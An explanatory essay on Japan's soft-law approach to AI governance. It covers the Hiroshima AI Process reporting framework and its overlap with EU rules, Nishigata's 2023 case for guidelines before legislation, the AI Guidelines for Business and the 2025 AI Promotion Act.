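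Public statements are still useful because journalists, customers and former employees can compare them with what the company does. The OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework* (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process) reports on interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants. It found that companies had different audiences in mind, including international bodies and policymakers, and that one typical motive was visibility in AI governance. A company that reports for visibility has a reason to describe its good practices and leave out its failures.

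The number of reports is a poor measure of how much of the industry the framework covers. The first 17 organizations to report, in April 2025, included Fayston Preparatory School as well as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. The reports also varied in length. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, lists 10 pages from the Japanese company ABEJA and 23 from Amazon. According to CAIDP, G7 ministers asked the OECD in December 2025 to make the reports easier to understand.

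The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, which partly meets Larter's request, and it covers AI agents. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice. Ticked boxes are easier to compare than written answers, but ticking one takes less effort than describing a real procedure.

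The latest figures are:

| | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Reports under the first version | 25 | 2025 |
| Organisations that pledged to use version 2.0 | More than 50 | May 2026 |
| Reports under version 2.0 | 31 | June to September 2026 |
| Countries and regions in the Friends Group | 66 | March 2026 |

Some organisations may have reported in both years, so adding the 25 and the 31 could count them twice. The 31 reports are well below the number of pledges, although organisations can still submit at any time. The OECD's (2026) list of pledges included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI but not Anthropic, which had reported in 2025 and may have reported again since the list was published.

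The Friends Group is a separate, voluntary group of governments that support the process. According to Teramura and Iida (2025), in *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework*, Japan launched it in May 2024 to reach countries outside the G7, and Iida was its chair by July 2025. The group met in Tokyo in March 2026 and announced an action plan for the year. It has 66 members, a large number for an initiative that began with seven countries and the EU, but a government can join without changing any of its laws. A linked community of 38 organisations includes companies, UN bodies and CAIDP.

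CAIDP supports the process but also criticizes it. In June 2025 it welcomed the first company reports as a meaningful step, but told G7 leaders that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. It also asked for a duty to terminate AI systems that evade human control, which none of the code's eleven headings includes.

### What a crosswalk can save a firm

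The most concrete form of interoperability so far is the crosswalk, a table that matches two frameworks clause by clause. In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 of the reporting framework with the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, CeSIA found that 80 per cent of the framework's questions concern requirements that the EU rules also cover, and that 58 per cent of those have strong or partial alignment.

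The questionnaire overlaps heavily with the EU rules, but the 80 per cent figure overstates the overlap. If the questionnaire had 100 questions, about 80 would deal with something in the EU rules, and about 46 of those would match strongly or partly. The other 34 would match more weakly, so a company would probably have to rewrite its EU material to answer them. The remaining 20 would need new answers.

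Incident reporting is one example, though it isn't taken from CeSIA's table. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the authorities. A provider therefore needs staff who watch for incidents, a way to judge how serious they are, and records of what happened. The Hiroshima questionnaire also covers incident management, so the provider can describe the same procedure there, although it may need to remove confidential details because the OECD publishes everything.

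The saving is much smaller in the other direction. A Japanese developer that has filed a Hiroshima report may have a good description of its procedure, which will help if it later enters the EU market. But describing a procedure to the OECD does not notify EU authorities of an actual incident. The OECD warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with other frameworks or equivalence to them. CeSIA's percentages measure how much of the questionnaire the EU rules cover, so they don't show how much of the EU rules the questionnaire covers.

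Salesforce, which has filed a report, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that the framework reduces fragmentation. But practitioners still face difficulties, even though many crosswalks already cover the OECD Principles, American and international standards, the EU codes and the Hiroshima process, according to the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2025). One expert group there proposed a "dynamic" map. A fixed table goes out of date whenever either side changes its text, as the OECD did in May 2026.

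In 2023 Nishigata was worried about the cost to firms of following several governments' rules at once. CeSIA's crosswalk mainly helps a company that has already paid to comply with EU law, by making an additional voluntary report cheaper, but it leaves the cost of complying with EU law about the same. For that cost to fall, the EU would have to accept a Hiroshima report, or an audit done under another country's rules, as evidence of compliance, and the Hiroshima code does not require it to.

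## The case for guidelines before legislation

Nishigata did not want Japan to add an AI law of its own to the rules that international firms already had to follow. At the Kyoto round table on 10 October 2023 he said it was "too early to introduce the legislation". He gave his reasons briefly and returned to the subject on a second panel the next morning. Two written summaries paraphrase what he said there. Put in order, his argument is roughly this:

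1. Japan's population is ageing, so the country needs more machines to sustain its economy and daily life.
2. Nobody yet knows how much AI can do for society, and Japan wants to find out.
3. AI is a moving target, so international rules should leave each government room to adapt them.
4. It is therefore too early for Japan to pass an AI law.

Nishigata never set out the argument in these steps. The first two points and the conclusion are in Digital Watch's transcript of the round table, while the third comes from a machine-written summary of the IGF panel. None of them is an objection to AI laws in general. Nishigata said Japan respected what the EU was doing, and he used the word "yet" when he said it was too early for legislation, which leaves room for a Japanese law later.

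### Ageing and the need for machines

The link to ageing is most direct in the summary of the second panel, which says Japan put innovation ahead of regulation because its labour force is shrinking. In such a country, AI that fills vacant jobs looks like a solution, and a government has less reason to slow it down.

Suzanne Akkabaoui, an adviser to Egypt's communications minister, spoke straight after Nishigata at the round table. "Unlike our friends in Japan, we are very young," she said. Many Egyptians worry that AI will take their jobs, so one of the main principles of Egypt's AI strategy is that AI should enhance human labour, not replace it. The strategy calls for an impact assessment of each AI product, including whether AI is the best solution to the problem. Her account supports Nishigata's view that governments need room to differ. It also shows that his point about ageing applies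 only to Japan and a few countries like it, and he didn't claim otherwise.

The argument is weakest where it moves from needing machines to not needing a law. A care home that is short of staff may want a robot to lift patients, but its manager will also want to know who pays if the robot drops someone. A clear liability rule could lead the home to buy the robot sooner. The best reply is that existing law already covers much of this, which is also the Japanese government's general position. Nishigata did not make that reply in the transcript. Prateek Sibal of UNESCO came closest, saying that judges in countries without AI rules can use human rights and data protection law against bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy. He added that about 5,000 judges, lawyers and other court professionals had used UNESCO's online course on AI and the rule of law.

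### Possibilities and known harms

Nishigata ended his main remarks by saying that Japan wanted to see more of what the technology can do for its own society and for the world. Others in Kyoto shared his caution. Xing Li, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, was concerned that early rules on generative AI could hinder innovation, and wanted academics and engineers to have space to experiment. An audience member at the same session described AI as more of an empirical science than an engineering product, because its designers often don't know what a system will do until they test it. A parliament that legislates this early has to guess which uses will matter.

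But some harms were already well known in 2023. Sibal mentioned cases in the Netherlands and Australia (the "Robodebt" scandal) in which governments used automated systems and thousands of people lost public benefits. Neither case involved generative AI. José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira, of the Brazilian research group LAPIN, said on the second panel that biometric surveillance was automating the racism of Brazil's criminal justice system. A government can regulate welfare decisions or police cameras without knowing what chatbots will be able to do in five years. Nishigata's argument from unknown possibilities therefore applies much better to new general-purpose models than to these older uses.

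Calling legislation "too early" also requires some idea of when it would no longer be too early, and Nishigata gave none in the transcript. One possible test is whether a serious harm appears that existing laws and voluntary measures can't deal with. The Cabinet Office later recommended something similar, reserving new regulation for cases where voluntary efforts fall short. But this test requires someone to look for such harms, and the first victims are hurt before new regulation can protect them.

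### Rules for a moving target

According to the IGF's report on the second panel, Nishigata said that AI evolves rapidly and that governance has to adapt to changing circumstances. A month later, the OECD revised its four-year-old definition of an AI system, which would have left any statute that had copied the 2019 wording out of date.

One answer to this comes from Thomas Schneider, who compared AI with engines and wanted to regulate it in the context where people use it. He said the context may not change as quickly as the tool, because people don't evolve as fast as their tools. For example, a law against discrimination in hiring does not need to mention how the hiring software works, so it can survive several generations of software.

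Schneider's approach is persuasive for a particular use such as hiring. It is harder to apply to the developer of a general-purpose model, which may be used in a hospital, a game and a bank at once. Owen Larter of Microsoft wanted safeguards in both the model and the application. Nishigata's case for flexibility is strongest for rules on models, because the techniques change fastest there and there is no single context to regulate.

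Seth Center of the US State Department agreed that speed and regulation are in "natural tension". He described the American companies' voluntary commitments as a bridge to a legal or regulatory framework. Larter called the industry's self-regulation "just the start" and said that the new technology would need new rules. Even the speakers who defended voluntary measures expected legislation to follow, and they said so more plainly than Nishigata did.

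### Certainty, incentives and consultation

Nishigata wanted to avoid putting more burden on business. Clara Neppel of the engineers' association IEEE thought uncertainty was itself a burden, and called the uncertainty facing companies "really bad". She said companies expected legal certainty and that voluntary and legal requirements had to be in balance. Her more basic objection was that protecting democracy and the rule of law is not the private sector's job. For children's online safety, for example, she thought a democratic process should decide what protection children get, and engineers can then work out how to check a user's age.

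A defender of Nishigata's position could say that an early law may also create uncertainty if legislators have to keep amending it. That reasonably answers the complaint about business planning, but not Neppel's point about democracy. Guidelines that describe how a company should treat people fairly can't give those people a right that a court will enforce.

Schneider was more sympathetic to voluntary rules. "Voluntary means like you can but you don't really have to," he said, but he added that with the right incentives a voluntary system may work better than a compulsory one that is too complicated to apply. The case for guidelines then depends on what companies gain by following them or lose by ignoring them. Nishigata does not mention incentives in the transcript or the summaries. The obvious ones are customers who ask about AI safeguards, public contracts, and the possibility that parliament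 will legislate if companies behave badly, which is an incentive only if companies believe it.

Maria Paz Canales of Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, asked who decides which risks matter. She had taken part in the consultations on the US risk management framework and acknowledged the good faith behind such efforts, but said that the people most affected were usually absent. They may know little about technical standards, but they can describe how they were refused housing, a job or health care.

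Her objection is serious for rules that officials revise often, because each revision means another meeting to attend. A participant from the accounting firm EY pointed out that small companies and civil society groups may not be able to afford a staff member for this work. The most practical answer probably came from Sibal, who said UNESCO had paid for some people's travel and time.

On the second panel, Nishigata reportedly said that the G7 lacked discussion of AI policy from the perspective of the Global South, the poorer countries mostly outside the G7 and OECD. He suggested using the Policy Network's new report to fill this gap and to look at how interoperability could work in each region. This would bring more countries into the discussion, but not necessarily the people in Japan whom AI affects.

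Listening to the Global South might also lead to more legislation. Laranjeira de Pereira said civil society groups in Brazil wanted to ban certain systems, and worried that competition between governments could become a race to the bottom. Sarayu Natarajan, the founder of India's Aapti Institute, called for concrete legal protections against disinformation. Nishigata wanted each government to be able to adapt international rules to its own needs, and some may choose to regulate much more strictly than Japan.

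### Nishigata on the risks of AI

Nishigata acknowledged at the round table that AI has drawbacks. According to the summary of the second panel, he wanted to discuss uncertainties and risks along with opportunities, and he considered human rights, safety, accountability and explainability fundamental. The only specific harms linked to his remarks are misinformation and disinformation.

In the transcript and the two summaries, Nishigata does not talk about people losing control of an AI system or about AI causing a catastrophe. This is weak evidence of what he thought, because the transcript is missing the beginning of his round-table talk and the summaries only paraphrase about eleven minutes of remarks on the second panel. Among the other speakers, Larter said that the most capable models might pose "very significant risks", and Center said the White House had tried to define the risks unique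 to them.

Waiting to legislate is reasonable when a government can see a harm, compensate the victims and correct the rules. If a company wrongly rejects job applicants, a court can order it to pay them and the ministry can improve its guidance. A government can't learn this way from a disaster it can't reverse. Someone who thinks such a disaster is plausible would want some binding rules in place before the evidence is complete, even if they slowed innovation somewhat. None of the remarks attributed to Nishigata in the transcript or the summaries address that concern.

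### The AI Guidelines for Business

Six months after the Kyoto meeting, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and the economy ministry published the AI Guidelines for Business. These merged MIC's 2017 and 2019 AI guidelines with the economy ministry's guidance on how companies should govern AI. MIC's text places them within "Society 5.0", Japan's idea of combining digital and physical systems to grow the economy and solve social problems together. This is close to Nishigata's view that AI can help an ageing country.

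The two ministries' *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2”* (2026) describes a main part, on why companies should act and what they should do, and an appendix on how to do it. The guidelines divide businesses into three kinds:

- **AI developers** build and train models and systems.
- **AI providers** put them into products and services.
- **AI business users** use those products and services in their work.

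For example, one company might train a language model, a second might build a recruitment tool on it, and a third might use the tool to choose staff. A single company can also have more than one role. Separating these roles helps because the developer may be the only one who knows what data went into the model, and only the employer sees which applicants the tool rejects.

A glossary entry, *AI Business Operator Guidelines (METI / MIC)*, lists the ten principles as human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. Under the guidelines, each business works on the first seven itself and on the last three with the rest of society. Controllability, which was a separate principle in Japan's 2016 proposal, is not among the ten. Developers of the most advanced systems should also follow the Hiroshima principles.

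The appendix organises the work as agile governance, the Japanese policy idea that people should keep revising the rules for a fast-moving technology. A company goes through a cycle:

1. Analyse the benefits and risks of the system, and how well the company can manage them.
2. Set goals for its use of AI.
3. Design procedures and assign responsibility for meeting those goals.
4. Run the system under those procedures, keeping records and explaining its use to those affected.
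5. Evaluate whether the procedures work, and improve them.
6. Look again at the technology, the law and public expectations, and change the goals if necessary.

If the employer in the example finds that its recruitment tool rejects many older applicants, evaluation might lead it to have a person review those rejections. If a new version of the tool also starts interviewing applicants, the employer has to go back to the beginning, because the risks and perhaps the goals are different. The method fits Nishigata's "moving target" well, but the company is mostly checking itself, so an employer that doesn't look at the ages of rejected applicants will not find the problem.

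The ministries have revised their own text quickly too. Version 1.0 came out on 19 April 2024, version 1.01 on 22 November 2024 and version 1.1 on 28 March 2025, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025). Version 1.2, which followed on 31 March 2026, covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and "physical AI", which acts through robots and other machines, according to another law firm's Oh-Ebashi Newsletter (2026). It also reorganised the section on risks and added advice about data that remains in hardware. Few parliaments could amend a statute three times in two years, so this is good evidence that guidelines are flexible. But each new version also gives small firms more to read, and Neppel's complaint about uncertainty applies here too.

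It is harder to tell whether Japanese firms follow the guidelines. Companies don't have to file anything showing that they do, so no public register records how many comply. Law firms explain each version to their clients, and one of them, Oh-Ebashi, tells companies working on agents or physical AI to consider carefully the risks the guidelines identify. This suggests some businesses take the guidelines seriously enough to pay for advice, but it doesn't show they change their products. The Japanese companies that have filed Hiroshima reports describe their practices publicly, but they did so voluntarily and are probably more careful than average.

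Microsoft's own account of its programme shows what following soft law can involve. Larter told the round table that the company had turned the OECD Principles into an internal standard with 14 goals and tens of requirements, which anyone developing or deploying AI there must follow. More than 350 people worked on responsible AI, and a central team tested products before release. Few Japanese firms could afford a programme of that size.

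### The AI Promotion Act

Japan passed an AI law fairly soon after Nishigata said it was too early for one. Parliament approved the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, about nineteen months after the Kyoto panels, and it came fully into force that September. Its purpose is very different from that of the EU's AI Act. The Japanese law has no list of prohibited systems and does not require licences or approval before release.

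The Act set up an AI Strategic Headquarters in the cabinet, led by the prime minister and including every other minister. This moved coordination of AI policy above MIC and the other ministries that work on it. The government must draw up a basic plan for AI and prepare guidelines in line with international norms. It must also study cases where improper use of AI infringes people's rights, and it can advise or guide the businesses concerned based on its findings.

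The Act gives businesses two main duties. They should try to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries, and they must cooperate with the government's measures. The first duty is unusual in a law about a risky technology, and it puts Nishigata's argument about machines and the economy almost directly into statute. The Act does not fine companies that fail in either duty. A company that breaks another law with AI, for example by mishandling personal data, can still be penalized under that law.

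The Act is largely consistent with what Nishigata said in 2023. He was comparing Japan with the EU, and Japan still has no general law that requires AI developers to test their models or fines them if they don't. The Act gives the government a legal basis for investigating harm, which guidelines alone did not. If investigators find problems that advice can't fix, their findings could be evidence for stricter legislation. For now, a company that doesn't cooperate faces few consequences under the Act, and Neppel's demand for legal certainty remains mostly unmet.

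The cabinet adopted the first basic plan in December 2025 under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who had brought AI to the G7 in 2016 as MIC minister. The government updated the business guidelines in March 2026. On 12 June it approved stricter guidelines for buying and using generative AI in government systems, with provisions on high-risk uses and the role of chief AI officers, according to Digital Watch's *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines* (2026). Procurement could provide some of the incentive that Schneider thought voluntary rules needed. A ministry can't fine a supplier under the AI Promotion Act for poor risk management, but it can require safeguards in a contract or buy from someone else.

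Nishigata's role in these later measures is unclear. Neither of his biographies mentions the guidelines or the Act, and the longer one predates both. His remarks in Kyoto match the policy that followed, but they also match what MIC had been doing since 2017, so the resemblance is not evidence that he drafted either text.
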